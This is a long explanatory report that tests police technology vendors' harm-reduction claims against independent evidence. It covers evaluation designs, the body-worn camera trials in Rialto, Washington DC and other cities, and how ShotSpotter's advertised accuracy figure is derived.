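# Police technology vendors' harm-reduction claims, the independent evidence, and lessons for auditing AI safety claims

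## What vendors promise and how a promise can be tested

Police technology vendors sell equipment and software to law enforcement agencies, from wearable cameras to programs that plan patrols. Many advertise their products by claiming that they reduce harm. These *harm-reduction claims* may concern injuries, deaths, crimes or how often officers use force. Criminologists, city auditors and journalists have checked some of these claims against evidence that the vendors did not control, with results ranging from support to flat contradiction. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now make similar claims about the safety of their systems, and outsiders who want to check them face many of the same difficulties.

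### Four products and their claims

Body-worn cameras clip to an officer's uniform and record encounters from the officer's viewpoint. Police departments use them to collect evidence and in the hope that people behave better on film. They buy them mostly from Axon Enterprise, an Arizona company called TASER International until 2017. The book chapter *Police Body-worn Cameras and Axon Enterprise's Claims in Media* (2021) describes Axon's control of the market as near-complete. A typical claim is the headline of a 2015 TASER International press release, *San Diego Police Department Reports 47% Drop in Use of Force*.

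Gunshot-detection systems use acoustic sensors placed across a neighbourhood. Software locates a bang by comparing when it reaches each sensor, then classifies the sound. A human reviewer confirms or rejects the result, and police get an alert within about a minute. The best-known system is ShotSpotter, whose maker, SoundThinking, reported over 170 customers in its *Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026). City police departments are the usual buyers. In its *ShotSpotter Frequently Asked Questions*, the company says that detection alone is no panacea, but that as part of a wider strategy it can shorten response times and help save people with gunshot wounds.

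Predictive policing software uses past crime reports to predict where and when crimes are most likely, so that officers can patrol there. PredPol, a California company later renamed Geolitica, sold such software to police departments and sheriff's offices. Its chief executive spoke of "double digit reductions in crime" in PredPol's *Predictive Policing Technology Dramatically Reducing Crime in Large & Small Communities* (2014). The company has since shut down, and its customers moved to SoundThinking, according to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023).

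A Taser is a hand-held weapon that locks a person's muscles with electricity for a few seconds, long enough for an officer to handcuff them. Most American patrol officers carry one, and APM Reports (2019) described Axon as a monopoly supplier in the United States. Axon claims in its *Resource Center* that Tasers have saved more than 300,000 people from death or serious injury.

### Why departments buy before the evidence exists

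Many vendor claims have no support that would survive even minimal scrutiny, according to Matthew Barter and Ian Adams in Police Chief Magazine's *Technology, Trust, and Taxpayer Dollars*. The structure of American policing partly explains why departments buy anyway. The country has more than 18,000 law enforcement agencies. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* points out that each makes its own decisions about AI products that it lacks the expertise and resources to assess. *Harmonizing Police Technology Acquisitions with Policing Strategy* (Haskins and Chapman, 2018) summarises, for the National Institute of Justice, a survey of more than 1,200 agencies. The survey found that purchases were often ad hoc and followed available funding, community demands and the preferences of senior staff more than any policing strategy.

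The public can also demand a technology before research has established its effects. Lum and Koper, in *Why "more research is needed" on police technology*, describe how the police killing of Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, in 2014 set off calls for body cameras when little was known about their effects. In Chicago, which has gone two years without gunshot detection, voters backed its return in November 2026, as CBS News reported in *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology*. The city council then gave the procurement chief 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay, according to Joanie Lum (2026), in *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*. What residents want is a legitimate input to the decision, but a referendum doesn't measure whether the sensors reduce shootings.

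Police may pay nothing for a technology at first. *An Overview of Police Technology Adoption and Efficacy*, from the Illinois state criminal justice research agency (ICJIA), notes that vendors lend equipment for trials and government grants pay for first purchases. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns against police surveillance, objects that free trials often escape the approval that a purchase would need. Its examples include Fall River, Massachusetts, where police declined to fund ShotSpotter's $90,000 annual fee but kept using the system when the company supplied it free. Trials can also lead to long-term use. Sacramento's council authorised its first ShotSpotter system in 2015 for a one-year test. Ten years later, in the City of Sacramento's *Gunfire Detection System* (2025), the police department recommended keeping the technology.

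Buying a new device early can still be reasonable, because nobody can measure its effect on injuries on the street until some department uses it there. Early purchase becomes a problem when the department learns nothing from it. Barter and Adams want departments to run a pilot with a comparison group before signing any multi-year subscription, since such contracts often renew automatically.

### Six ways to test a claim

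A study's result depends a good deal on the comparison it uses. CrimeSolutions' *Body-worn Cameras*, part of the US Justice Department's ratings site, rates one camera programme "Ineffective" and another, judged on deaths, "Promising". An invented city, Harwick, can show how studies of the same product reach different results. Harwick has two police precincts, East and West, with 200 patrol officers each, and a vendor has told its council that body cameras reduce the use of force.

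Suppose East gets cameras in January. Its officers used force 100 times in the year before and 70 times in the year after, so the vendor announces a 30% reduction based on this *before-and-after comparison*. The comparison shows that the recorded count fell, but it rules out almost no rival explanation. A new training course may have begun that spring, or officers may have made fewer arrests. If the chief picked East because it had just had an unusually violent year, the count would probably have dropped without cameras. Vendors sometimes acknowledge this limit. In Axon's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the chief executive says it is "too early to claim direct causation" for a national fall in gun deaths between police and public.

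A *quasi-experiment* adds a comparison group without random assignment. West had no cameras, and its count fell from 100 to 80. If East would otherwise have followed the same path, cameras account for the remaining 10 incidents, a third of the advertised effect. Subtracting West's drop removes the effect of anything that changed both precincts equally, such as a new city-wide policy on force, but not the effect of a change in East alone, such as a stricter commander. Analysts usually check whether the two precincts' counts moved together in earlier years. If they did, the assumption is more believable, though still unproven.

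If Harwick had equipped both precincts at once, West could not serve as a comparison. Researchers could instead build a *synthetic control* from cities that did not buy cameras. Even if no single city resembles Harwick, a blend of 50% of one, 30% of another and 20% of a third might closely match its use-of-force counts over the previous ten years. If Harwick then records 150 incidents and the blend gives 165, the estimated effect is 15 fewer incidents. This method removes trends that the cities share and prevents an analyst from picking one flattering comparator. It cannot separate the cameras' effect from that of a scandal that changed behaviour only in Harwick in the same month. To check how easily chance could produce a gap of 15, researchers repeat the exercise on each city that never bought cameras. If many of them show gaps that large, Harwick's gap is weak evidence that the cameras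 had an effect.

A *comparison at a boundary* uses geography instead. If only East has cameras, an analyst compares uses of force within two blocks of the precinct line on either side. Streets that close together have similar residents and crime, so the comparison removes most differences between neighbourhoods. It doesn't remove differences that begin exactly at the line, such as having different commanders. The result also applies only to the strip near the line, which may be nothing like the centre of East.

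In a *randomised controlled trial*, chance decides who gets the technology. Harwick draws lots among its 400 officers and gives cameras to 200. Any other differences between the two groups, including unmeasured ones such as temperament, are then due to chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance tends to produce. This makes it the strongest design described here. However, the effect may differ in a city with different rules, and if half the officers given cameras leave them switched off, the trial measures the effect of issuing cameras rather than of recording.

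The sixth method, an *audit against records*, checks a product's output, item by item, against records of what happened. It needs no comparison group. If the vendor says its cameras capture nearly every use of force, an auditor can take East's 70 force reports and look for matching video. Finding it for only 42 of them, or 60%, would refute the claim. Sankin (2023), a reporter at the news site The Markup, used this method to check crime predictions against crime reports. An audit cannot show whether force fell because of the cameras, and it misses anything the records omit, such as force that no officer wrote up. It can still weaken a harm-reduction claim, because a camera that was not recording is unlikely to have restrained anyone.

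### Units, spillover and plans made in advance

Whoever runs a trial must choose the *unit of randomisation*, which is what gets randomly assigned. Harwick could assign officers, shifts or whole precincts. The choice affects the risk of *spillover*, where the technology also influences the comparison group. If the city assigns officers, two may answer the same call, and a camera worn by one will film both. If it assigns shifts, the same officer may wear a camera on Monday and none on Tuesday, and Monday's habits may carry over. In both cases the groups become more alike, which makes a real effect look smaller. Spillover can also make an effect look larger. If officers with cameras leave the roughest arrests to colleagues without them, the camera group will use less force and the comparison group more, even though the total stays the same.

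Larger units contain spillover better, but there are fewer of them. Assigning Harwick's two precincts by coin toss would put one precinct in each group, and no analysis could separate the effect of the cameras from the other differences between East and West. Having 400 officers inside those precincts does not help, because a single coin toss would assign all of them.

*Pre-registration* means publishing, before data collection begins, which outcome will count, over what period, and how it will be analyzed. Without it, a researcher can measure complaints, injuries, arrests, pepper spray use and a dozen other outcomes, then report whichever improved. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, a useless product tested on 20 unrelated outcomes has a 64% chance of appearing to affect at least one. Barter and Adams similarly advise police chiefs to define success at the start and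 not redefine it midway.

### What a small study can and cannot show

Suppose the Harwick trial measures serious injuries during arrests, and officers without cameras cause ten while officers with cameras cause seven. A 30% cut would be well worth having, but this difference could be chance, since a group that averages ten injuries a year will have six in some years and fourteen in others even if nothing changes.

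A *confidence interval* puts a range on this uncertainty. Over many repeated studies, 95% of the 95% intervals would contain the true effect. OES's *Communicating evidence*, a guide from a US federal evaluation team, recommends reading the interval as the set of effects that the data cannot reject. For two counts *a* and *b* from groups of equal size, the standard error of the logarithm of their ratio is roughly √(1/*a* + 1/*b*), which is 0.49 for counts of ten and seven. The logarithm of the observed ratio, 0.7, is −0.36, and going 1.96 standard errors either way gives −1.32 to 0.61, or ratios from 0.27 to 1.84. The trial is therefore consistent with anything from a 73% fall in injuries to an 84% rise.

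*Statistical power* is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if that effect exists. In the table, the observed fall is always 30% and only the number of injuries changes. The calculations assume that injuries are independent. If a few officers cause most of them, the true uncertainty is greater than the table shows.

| Injuries without cameras | Injuries with cameras | 95% confidence interval for the change | Power to detect a true 30% fall |
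|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 73% fall to 84% rise | 11% |
| 30 | 21 | 60% fall to 22% rise | 24% |
| 100 | 70 | 48% fall to 5% fall | 63% |
| 150 | 105 | 45% fall to 10% fall | 80% |

The ten-and-seven trial gives a *null result*, one that can't be distinguished from no effect. A critic who reports on this basis that "cameras do not reduce injuries" is as wrong as a vendor who reports a 30% cut. OES suggests multiplying the standard error by 2.8 to get the smallest effect the study had an 80% chance of detecting, and comparing that with the smallest effect that would matter to the buyer. For this trial, the smallest such effect is a fall of about three-quarters. If Harwick's council would pay for a 20% fall, the trial doesn't settle whether the cameras achieve it.

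Some null results are informative. With 1,000 injuries in one group and 990 in the other, the interval runs from a 9% fall to an 8% rise, so the council can rule out the 20% fall it hoped for. Showing that a product does no harm is a separate task, because the data must rule out any worsening large enough to matter, and the small trial's data can't do that either.

Many studies use a *proxy outcome*, a measure that stands in for the harm itself, because the harm is rare. Harwick has far more force reports than serious injuries, so counting reports gives a study more statistical power. But officers on camera may report force more fully, so reports could rise while injuries fall. In gunshot detection, response time often stands in for deaths. Barter and Adams think the technology may well speed up notification and evidence recovery, but that existing research makes large reductions in gun homicide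 unlikely. A department would therefore have bought sensibly if it wanted faster notification and evidence recovery, but not if it wanted far fewer gun homicides.

### Three meanings of "independent"

Vendors and critics both call studies independent, but the word can refer to who funds a study, who holds its data or who controls its publication. Harwick might pay a university to run its trial, so that no researcher depends on Harwick for income. But if the video and activation logs are on Harwick's servers, Harwick decides what the university sees. Or the researchers might hold all the data under a contract that lets Harwick block the report. Favourable findings would then be published and unfavourable ones withheld, and readers of the published studies couldn't tell. Evidence is fully independent when the seller neither pays nor employs the researchers, and the researchers control the analysis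 and its publication.

Access to data is often the hardest of these to secure. The Markup (2021) found few independent, empirical reviews of predictive policing software, years after departments had begun to use it. Customers can supply data too, since they keep their own records. Sankin got his crime reports from a New Jersey police department that had bought the software. But customers also have a stake in the findings. A police chief who championed a purchase, for example, has reasons to want good news about it. SoundThinking's *Gunshot Detection Technology* lists a report by Pittsburgh's city controller as independent research. The controller does not work for the company, but the office reviews the spending of a city that had bought the product.

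Independence also doesn't fix a weak design. If an independent university team compared East before and after it introduced cameras, the team still couldn't separate the effect of the cameras from that of the training course. A vendor-funded trial would deserve more trust on that question if it assigned officers at random, registered its plan in advance and made its data public.

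## Body-worn cameras and the use of force

In February 2012, police in Rialto, a Californian city of about 100,000 people, began the first randomised controlled trial of body-worn cameras. TASER International supplied the cameras, a new model called the AXON Flex, and soon used the results to sell them. In the company's *Annual Report, Taser Intl, 2012*, chief executive Rick Smith told shareholders about a controlled study that Rialto's police chief had run with Cambridge University. He wrote that the cameras had contributed to an 87.5% reduction in complaints against police and that officers had been 2.5 times more likely to use force before they had cameras.

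Buyers, a federal judge and TASER International repeated the figures. The police chief of Surprise, Arizona, whose department bought the AXON Flex, mentioned in TASER International's *Agency Deploys 61 Cameras with EVIDENCE.com Service* that complaints in Rialto had fallen from 24 to 3. In 2013 Judge Shira Scheindlin cited the fall in complaints when she ordered some New York officers to wear cameras. Farrar and Ariel (2014) later quoted that passage of her ruling in a talk at Stanford, *The Rialto Police Department's Body-Worn Video Camera Experiment*. *TASER Unveils New AXON Signal(TM) Wireless Activation Technology*, a press release for a device that activates cameras wirelessly, rounded the results to 88% fewer complaints and 60% fewer uses of force.

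All of these figures compare the trial year with the year before, not the randomly assigned groups with each other. The comparison between those groups gave a much less certain result for force and no sign of a benefit for complaints. Farrar and Ariel, who ran the trial, presented the same percentages, so the company didn't invent the year-on-year comparison. But a shareholder who read about a "controlled study" would naturally have assumed that the percentages came from a comparison with the control group.

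The 47% drop in TASER International's San Diego headline also comes from a before-and-after comparison, and the company's release states that the earlier periods were without cameras. According to the release, the figure covers only "personal body" force, while pepper spray use fell by 31%. More recently, Axon's chief executive has linked the company's hopes for fewer deaths to Tasers and officer training.

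### What the Rialto trial measured

*The Effect of Police Body-Worn Cameras on Use of Force* (Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland, 2014) reports a 12-month trial involving all 54 of Rialto's frontline officers. Each week, a computer program decided which of the coming shifts would have cameras, assigning 489 shifts to cameras and 499 to none over the year, with about ten officers on each shift. On camera shifts, officers had to record every encounter with the public, except those involving informants or sexual assaults on minors. They also had to tell people they were being recorded, so the trial tested cameras together with a spoken warning and a strict recording rule.

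The researchers would have preferred to assign cameras by officer, but two groups of 27 could have revealed only a very large effect. Rialto's officers also worked in changing teams and sometimes in pairs, so officers from both groups would have attended the same incidents. Assigning cameras by shift gave the researchers 988 units instead of 54. But the same officers then worked both with and without cameras, so a few forceful officers could make the result less certain than the paper's calculations suggest.

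Officers used force 25 times during the trial year, 8 times on camera shifts and 17 times on the others. The count covers pepper spray, batons, Tasers, dog bites, guns and any physical force beyond basic holds. In the main statistical model, the rate of force without cameras was 2.08 times the rate with them (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 4.78). This is equivalent to a 52% lower rate with cameras, with a confidence interval from 79% lower to 10% higher.

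A second calculation, based on force per 1,000 contacts with the public, did find a statistically significant difference, and CrimeSolutions describes it as significant. The result is encouraging but depends on very few events. If four of the 17 incidents on shifts without cameras had happened on camera shifts instead, the counts would have been 12 with cameras and 13 without. Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland (2020) later issued a corrected results table and said the findings still held.

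The randomised comparison includes only three complaints, two about shifts with cameras and one about shifts without them. The advertised 87.5% reduction comes from the yearly totals, which Farrar and Ariel listed in their talk.

| Period | Uses of force | Complaints |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 70 | 36 |
| 2010 | 65 | 51 |
| Year before the trial | 61 | 24 |
| Trial year | 25 | 3 |
| Year after the trial | 33 | 4 |

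Complaints had already halved between 2010 and the year before the trial, when nobody wore a camera. Use-of-force incidents, by contrast, had stayed between 60 and 70 a year, so a drop to 25 is too large to be ordinary variation. The journal article gives 67 incidents for the year before the trial, which would make the drop larger. But shifts without cameras also saw most of this drop. They had 17 incidents in 499 shifts, equivalent to about 34 a year across all shifts, which is 45% below the previous year's total.

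Ariel and colleagues suspect spillover, meaning that officers learned restraint on camera shifts and kept the habit on the others. If so, the randomised comparison understates the cameras' effect. The same pattern would appear, however, if officers had become more careful because their chief was running an experiment on force, or if they had reported less of the force they used. The researchers acknowledge both possibilities. Rialto had no comparison city, so its data can't show which explanation is right.

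That chief was Tony Farrar, who led the trial for his thesis at Cambridge and is a co-author of the article. His department and a Cambridge research centre paid for the research. TASER International, which sells the cameras, provided them and the video storage system, and the researchers had full access to the recordings. The trade site Police1 described the study as the work of Rialto police and TASER International, although the company didn't control the analysis. The article warns that the effect may not carry over to larger departments where the chief is less involved, and recommends replications before wider adoption.

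### Washington assigns cameras to officers

The police department in Washington, DC, had enough officers to avoid Rialto's compromise, in which the same officers worked both with and without cameras and could carry habits from one condition to the other. The department worked with The Lab @ DC, a research group inside the city government, and a Yale political scientist. *Evaluating the Effects of Police Body-Worn Cameras* (Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, 2017) reports the trial, which randomly assigned 2,224 officers, 1,189 to wear cameras and 1,035 to go without. In most districts, the researchers first paired officers of similar sex, race, length of service and record of using force, then picked one of each pair at random.

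City law required cameras for every officer by the end of 2016, which set the trial's end date. Cameras reached two districts in June 2015 and the other five between March and May 2016. To treat the districts alike, the researchers counted events in each one for the first 212 days (about seven months) after its cameras arrived. They published their analysis plan before seeing any data, presented it at 11 public and professional events, and had two teams run the statistics separately. The Lab @ DC's *Do body-worn cameras influence police-community interactions?* explains that people tend to judge a study's methods by whether they like its results, and that discussing the methods first guards against this.

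The table gives results for the 1,922 officers in patrol districts, with all rates per 1,000 officers per year. The estimates come from the supplement to *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, 2019), and the intervals are calculated from its standard errors.

| Outcome | Rate without cameras | Difference with cameras | 95% confidence interval | Interval as a percentage of the rate without cameras |
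|---|---|---|---|---|
| All uses of force | 807 | +74 | −97 to +244 | 12% fall to 30% rise |
| Serious uses of force | 36 | +14 | −14 to +41 | 38% fall to 114% rise |
| Complaints | 280 | +57 | −24 to +138 | 9% fall to 49% rise |
| Arrest charges prosecuted | 33,139 | +2,422 | −2,738 to +7,582 | 8% fall to 23% rise |
| Charges ending in a plea | 1,349 | +63 | −629 to +755 | 47% fall to 56% rise |
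| Guilty verdicts at trial | 40 | +14 | −26 to +53 | 65% fall to 133% rise |

Every interval includes zero. Officers with cameras recorded slightly more force and drew slightly more complaints than officers without them, but chance could easily produce differences of that size. Adjusting for officers' backgrounds and earlier records raises the estimate for force to 133 extra incidents, which is still not significant. The court results are weaker evidence because the researchers could follow only the charges on which police had made an arrest, and lost track of a case if prosecutors changed the charge.

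Yokum and colleagues consider the sample large enough to detect small effects on force and complaints. That is true if "small" means small relative to the variation between officers, but the detectable effects are larger as percentages. The trial had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 30% in force or 41% in complaints, based on multiplying the standard error by 2.8, as OES suggests. The confidence interval is more informative here, because the estimated effect on force was an increase. If the two groups didn't influence each other, a fall in force of more than 12% is hard to reconcile with the data.

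The data are public, and *Errata On Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019)* reports a complete recalculation. It corrects five minor errors, such as the number of videos an officer with a camera uploaded in a year (663, not 665), and reproduces every effect estimate.

### What shared calls could hide

Washington's design prevents an officer's time with a camera from affecting how he behaves without one, but officers with cameras can still influence colleagues in the comparison group. Yokum and colleagues found that only about 30% of calls that generated a case number had no camera-wearing officer on the scene. Many officers in the comparison group must therefore have worked in front of a colleague's camera.

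A hypothetical case shows how much this could matter. Suppose a camera at the scene cuts everyone's use of force by 25%, and officers without cameras have a camera-wearing colleague beside them at 60% of the relevant incidents. Camera-wearing officers then use 25% less force than they otherwise would, and the comparison group uses 15% less. The trial would show a difference of only 12%, at the edge of Washington's interval. It could therefore have missed a useful effect, but not one as large as the 59% cut advertised from Rialto, which on the same assumptions would appear as a difference of about 37%.

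Comparing the two groups could not reveal a change that affected the whole department equally. If the arrival of cameras made force less acceptable to every officer, both groups would use less force and the difference between them would stay near zero.

Washington's streets also had plenty of cameras before the trial, on phones and buildings, so adding body-worn cameras may have changed little. The researchers tested this idea with an unplanned analysis of force used at night, when bystanders' cameras record less. At night, officers with body-worn cameras had 33 fewer incidents per 1,000 officers per year, but the interval ran from a 34% fall to a 20% rise, so the test was inconclusive.

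### Other cities and the pooled results

Ariel and his colleagues repeated the Rialto design in several British and American police forces. According to Yokum and colleagues' summary, use of force rose at some sites and fell at others. In *Contagious Accountability*, Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues (2016) found that complaints fell by 93% from the year before the trials, but did not differ significantly between shifts with and without cameras.

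The title reflects the study's interpretation that accountability spread from shifts with cameras to shifts without them. A fall at several sites is less likely to be a local coincidence than a fall in Rialto alone. But forces that volunteer for such a trial may also be tightening supervision in other ways, and the study had no forces outside the trial for comparison. News reports presented the cameras as the cause. When Chicago expanded its programme, WTTW (2017) told viewers that cameras had led to the 93% reduction.

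A trial in Las Vegas, led by the criminologist Anthony Braga, produced the result that camera sellers hope for. Among more than 400 officers who volunteered for the trial, those randomly assigned cameras generated fewer complaints and fewer reports of force than those without, and they made more arrests and issued more citations. The trial assigned individual officers, as Washington's did, so the unit of assignment can't explain why the two cities got different results. Volunteers may respond to a camera differently from officers who, like Washington's, had no choice.

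Braga also worked on a New York trial that assigned cameras by precinct, across 40 precincts, rather than by officer. Every eligible officer in a camera precinct got one, so officers who responded to a call together were usually in the same group. Complaints fell by about 21% relative to the comparison precincts, but there was no detectable change in the use of force. Officers with cameras also filed about 39% more stop reports.

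Cameras reached Chicago's 22 police districts at different times, so the economist Toshio Ferrazares could compare districts that already had them with districts still waiting. In this quasi-experiment, he found that complaints about force fell by more than a quarter. ProPublica reports that shootings and uses of force by Chicago officers have declined in recent years, but that trend has no comparison group.

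New York and Chicago equipped whole areas with cameras, and complaints fell relative to areas without them. In Washington, officers with and without cameras worked the same calls, and complaints did not fall. We would expect this pattern if spillover had hidden an effect on complaints in Washington, but three cities are too few to establish that, and complaints fell in Las Vegas even though cameras were assigned to individual officers. The argument is weaker for force, since New York's trial limited spillover and still detected no change.

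*Body-worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior* (Lum, Koper and colleagues, 2020), a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration, combined 30 studies completed by September 2019. It gives more weight to more precise studies and allows the true effect to vary between places. Its average estimates for the main outcomes follow.

| Outcome | Average change with cameras | 95% confidence interval |
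|---|---|---|
| Use of force | 6.8% fall | 19.5% fall to 7.9% rise |
| Complaints | 16.6% fall | 30.0% fall to 0.7% fall |
| Arrests | 3.9% fall | 12.7% fall to 5.8% rise |
| Assaults on or resistance to officers | 15.9% rise | 4.9% fall to 41.3% rise |

The estimate for force is compatible with both a worthwhile reduction and a small increase. It is hard to reconcile with an average reduction near 59%, though Lum and colleagues warn that contact between groups probably affected many of the studies. Complaints appear to fall on average, but the interval only just excludes zero. Results also varied widely between places, so a department can't assume it will get the average effect. CrimeSolutions, for example, gives one randomised Australian programme its "Negative Effects" rating for both force and complaints.

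### Do recording rules explain the disagreement?

Ariel and his colleagues attribute much of the variation to officers' freedom to decide when to record. In a 2016 paper they divided ten trials by how closely officers had followed the instruction to keep cameras on. In trials where officers complied, they used 37% less force on camera shifts than on other shifts, but where they chose when to record, they used 71% more. One possible reason is that a camera running from the start calms both sides, whereas one that an officer switches on during an argument can look like a threat.

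The trials did not randomly assign officers' discretion over when to record. An officer who expects a fight may start recording for that reason, in which case the danger explains both the recording and the use of force. Police forces whose officers ignore instructions may also have weaker supervision generally. The comparison between compliant and non-compliant trials is therefore closer to a quasi-experiment than to a randomised trial, even though each of the ten trials randomised its shifts.

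Evidence from Washington helps test whether strict recording is enough to cut force by a third. Officers there had to start recording as soon as they received a call. Yokum and colleagues found that on 98% of days in 2016 there was at least one video, on average, for every call that a camera-wearing officer attended. If strict recording were enough, Washington should have seen some sign of it. The evidence isn't decisive, however, because the video count doesn't show whether officers pressed record before an encounter or halfway through.

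Lum and colleagues likewise found that cameras may be more likely to reduce force where departments tightly restrict officers' discretion over when to record, and they call for more research. A direct test would give every officer a camera and randomly select half the officers to have theirs activate automatically. Wireless triggers, which TASER International was advertising years ago, make such a test practical. The question matters in cities such as Chicago, where officers have a history of failing to turn their cameras on, according to ProPublica.

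### Starting points, records and time

Cameras have less room to reduce force in a department that already controls it well. In the late 1990s the US Justice Department found a pattern of excessive force by Washington's police. The city agreed to reforms in 2001, federal oversight ended in 2008, and an audit published in 2016 found the reforms still in place. Rialto probably had more room for improvement. It recorded 61 incidents in the year before its trial, or 1.1 per frontline officer, compared with 0.8 per officer a year in Washington's comparison group. The gap may be wider than these figures suggest, because Rialto counted an incident once even if three officers used force in it. But Las Vegas had also gone through a federally supported reform programme before its trial, and its officers still used less force with cameras, so a department's starting point may be only part of the explanation.

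Nearly all these studies count force that officers reported, and officers may report more of it when they are on camera. The extra stop reports in New York suggest that cameras can increase reporting. Washington's researchers expected this problem and looked separately at serious force, which officers would find harder to leave unreported. They found no fall in serious force either, but such incidents were so rare that the interval runs from a 38% fall to a 114% rise.

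Complaints against police may fall because officers behave better, or because people decide not to complain once they know a recording exists. Some of these people would have made false accusations, while others may have had real grievances but little faith in the process. Lum and colleagues conclude that existing research can't distinguish between these explanations.

It is also unclear whose behaviour a camera is supposed to change. Rialto's officers told people they were being filmed, but three studies cited by Lum and colleagues found that most people couldn't remember whether the officer had worn a camera. *Body-worn cameras to prevent workplace aggression among ticket inspectors* is a plan for a randomised trial outside policing that focuses on the public's behaviour, namely aggression towards the person wearing the camera.

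Cameras could also increase force. Brookings' *Do body-worn cameras improve police behavior?* suggests that some officers hold back in borderline situations because they fear a false accusation. They may be more willing to act when video can back them up. If so, a department-wide average could show no effect because cameras restrain some officers and embolden others.

Short trials may also miss slower changes. Washington's officers knew that everyone would have a camera within months. According to a Cato Institute (2023) study of New York's permanent, phased introduction of cameras, neither officers nor residents could "wait out" the programme. A permanent programme also gives the novelty time to wear off, so the effects could shrink over time instead of growing.

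### Reasons to keep cameras that have little effect on force

According to a Brookings article, Washington spent $1 million on cameras and expected to pay another $2 million a year for data storage. The article concludes that the city might do better to spend the money elsewhere. Its author, who worked at The Lab @ DC but not on the trial, puts the cameras' extra value in Washington at about zero. That claim is too strong, because the intervals include a modest reduction in force. Washington's police have kept the cameras, and The Lab @ DC describes them as useful for training, resolving complaints and showing what happened in individual encounters.

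Sahin, Tekin and Topalli (2021) used the staggered arrival of cameras across Chicago's districts to study how investigators decided complaints filed between 2012 and 2020. After cameras arrived, investigators closed fewer cases for lack of evidence and upheld more complaints. But in Washington's trial, researchers detected no change in the number of complaints that investigators dropped for insufficient facts.

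Governments still turn to body-worn cameras after police killings. In early 2026, after immigration and border officers killed two protesters in Minneapolis, the US government said it would immediately give cameras to all Homeland Security officers in the city and later to federal officers nationwide. Common Dreams, reporting the announcement, called the research on the cameras' effects inconsistent. The American trials described here took place in city police departments, whose patrol officers do different work from immigration agents and answer to different supervisors.

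## How accurate gunshot-detection alerts are

A gunshot detector can mistake another noise, such as a firework, for gunfire, or it can miss a real gunshot. SoundThinking advertises ShotSpotter as 97% accurate, with a false positive rate of 0.5%. Yet auditors in Chicago and New York reported that officers usually found evidence of gunfire after only one or two alerts in ten. The figures differ mostly because the company and the auditors treat differently the alerts whose cause was never established.

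### From a bang to a police dispatch

*SoundThinking's Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method* (Max, 2023) reports that ShotSpotter's microphones sit on rooftops and utility poles, with an average of 15 to 20 per square mile. Max heads the forensic science division of the public defender's office in Cook County, which includes Chicago, so his colleagues have to contest ShotSpotter evidence in court. ShotSpotter's own engineers explain the technical steps in *Precision and accuracy of acoustic gunshot location in an urban environment* (Calhoun, Dunson and colleagues, 2021).

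Each sensor picks out sounds that start suddenly and notes when they arrive, using a clock set by GPS. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so if a bang reaches one sensor a second before another, its source is about 340 metres closer to the first. For a sensor at position (*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*) that picks up the bang at time *tᵢ*,

√((*x* − *xᵢ*)² + (*y* − *yᵢ*)²) = *c*(*tᵢ* − *t*)

where (*x*, *y*) is the shooter's position, *t* is the moment of firing and *c* is the speed of sound. The equation has three unknowns, so the system needs at least three sensors, and a fourth rules out cases with two possible answers. An echo off a building arrives late and would put the shooter in the wrong place. The software therefore looks for the largest set of arrival times that fit a single source and ignores the rest.

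The software then turns the sound from the two nearest sensors into images of its waveform and frequencies, and an image-recognition program checks whether they look like gunfire. The images also show the time and recent incidents nearby, so the program doesn't rely on sound alone. It was trained on recordings that human reviewers had labelled. Calhoun and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers rarely had independent proof, such as shell casings, and that some labels are probably wrong.

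Finally, a SoundThinking employee listens to the recording, looks at the waveform and sends or dismisses the alert. Over 11 months of 2021, these reviewers rejected 94% of the Chicago sounds that the software had labelled as gunfire. Max argues that either the software is highly inaccurate or the reviewers are wrongly overruling it. Another possible explanation is that the software flags doubtful sounds by design, since Calhoun and colleagues say the company tunes it to miss as little gunfire as possible. In that case, the system's accuracy depends heavily on reviewers who make each decision in under a minute. Max says the company has never run the large-scale tests of examiners' error rates that other forensic fields expect.

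In Chicago, a police analyst passed each alert to the city's emergency office, which sent officers to the scene. The officers looked for victims, shell casings and witnesses, then reported an outcome code.

### Where the 97% comes from

In *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood*, SoundThinking cites the consulting firm Edgeworth Analytics as the source of its figures. SoundThinking commissioned the firm's work, so this report doesn't count it as independent evidence. Edgeworth's *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022) covers about 672,000 alerts from 2019 to 2021 and gives an accuracy of 97.69% and a false positive rate of 0.36%, slightly better than the advertised figures.

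The audit counts four kinds of error:

- a false positive, where ShotSpotter sent an alert but there was no gunfire;
- a false negative, where the sensors picked up gunfire but no alert went out;
- a missed incident, where the sensors did not detect the gunfire;
- a mislocated incident, where the alert was more than 25 metres from the true position.

SoundThinking counts an error only if a customer reports it and the company agrees after reviewing the incident. It also excludes gunfire that ShotSpotter isn't designed to detect, such as shots indoors. Edgeworth checked that the company's records matched the monthly scorecards sent to customers, then recalculated the rates. Edgeworth did not request recordings or police files, so it could not check whether individual alerts were gunfire.

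SoundThinking counts an alert as correct if nobody reports back on it. Suppose a city receives 1,000 alerts and 400 of them are fireworks. If police report five of those 400 as errors and SoundThinking accepts four of the reports, the city's calculated false positive rate is 0.4%.

Chicago's records suggest that police often don't tell ShotSpotter when an alert may be wrong. According to Max, the company produced 27 notices in response to a subpoena for every notice in which the city had asked it to reclassify an incident in 2020. Chicago police responded to 34,167 alerts that year, about one in seven of the company's total. Even if all 27 notices had concerned false positives and the company had accepted every one, the city's false positive rate based on those notices would have been below 0.1%. Officers recorded evidence of a gun crime after only 3,242 of the alerts.

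Edgeworth Analytics considered whether some customers report too few errors. When it removed the 10% of customers who reported least, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The result was similar when it assumed that these customers had reported as often as the customer at the 10th percentile, but that customer still reports less often than about 90% of the others. Both tests show that the customers who report least don't distort the average, but not whether customers in general report most errors, as the 97% figure requires. It would have been better for auditors to investigate a random sample of alerts that nobody had commented on.

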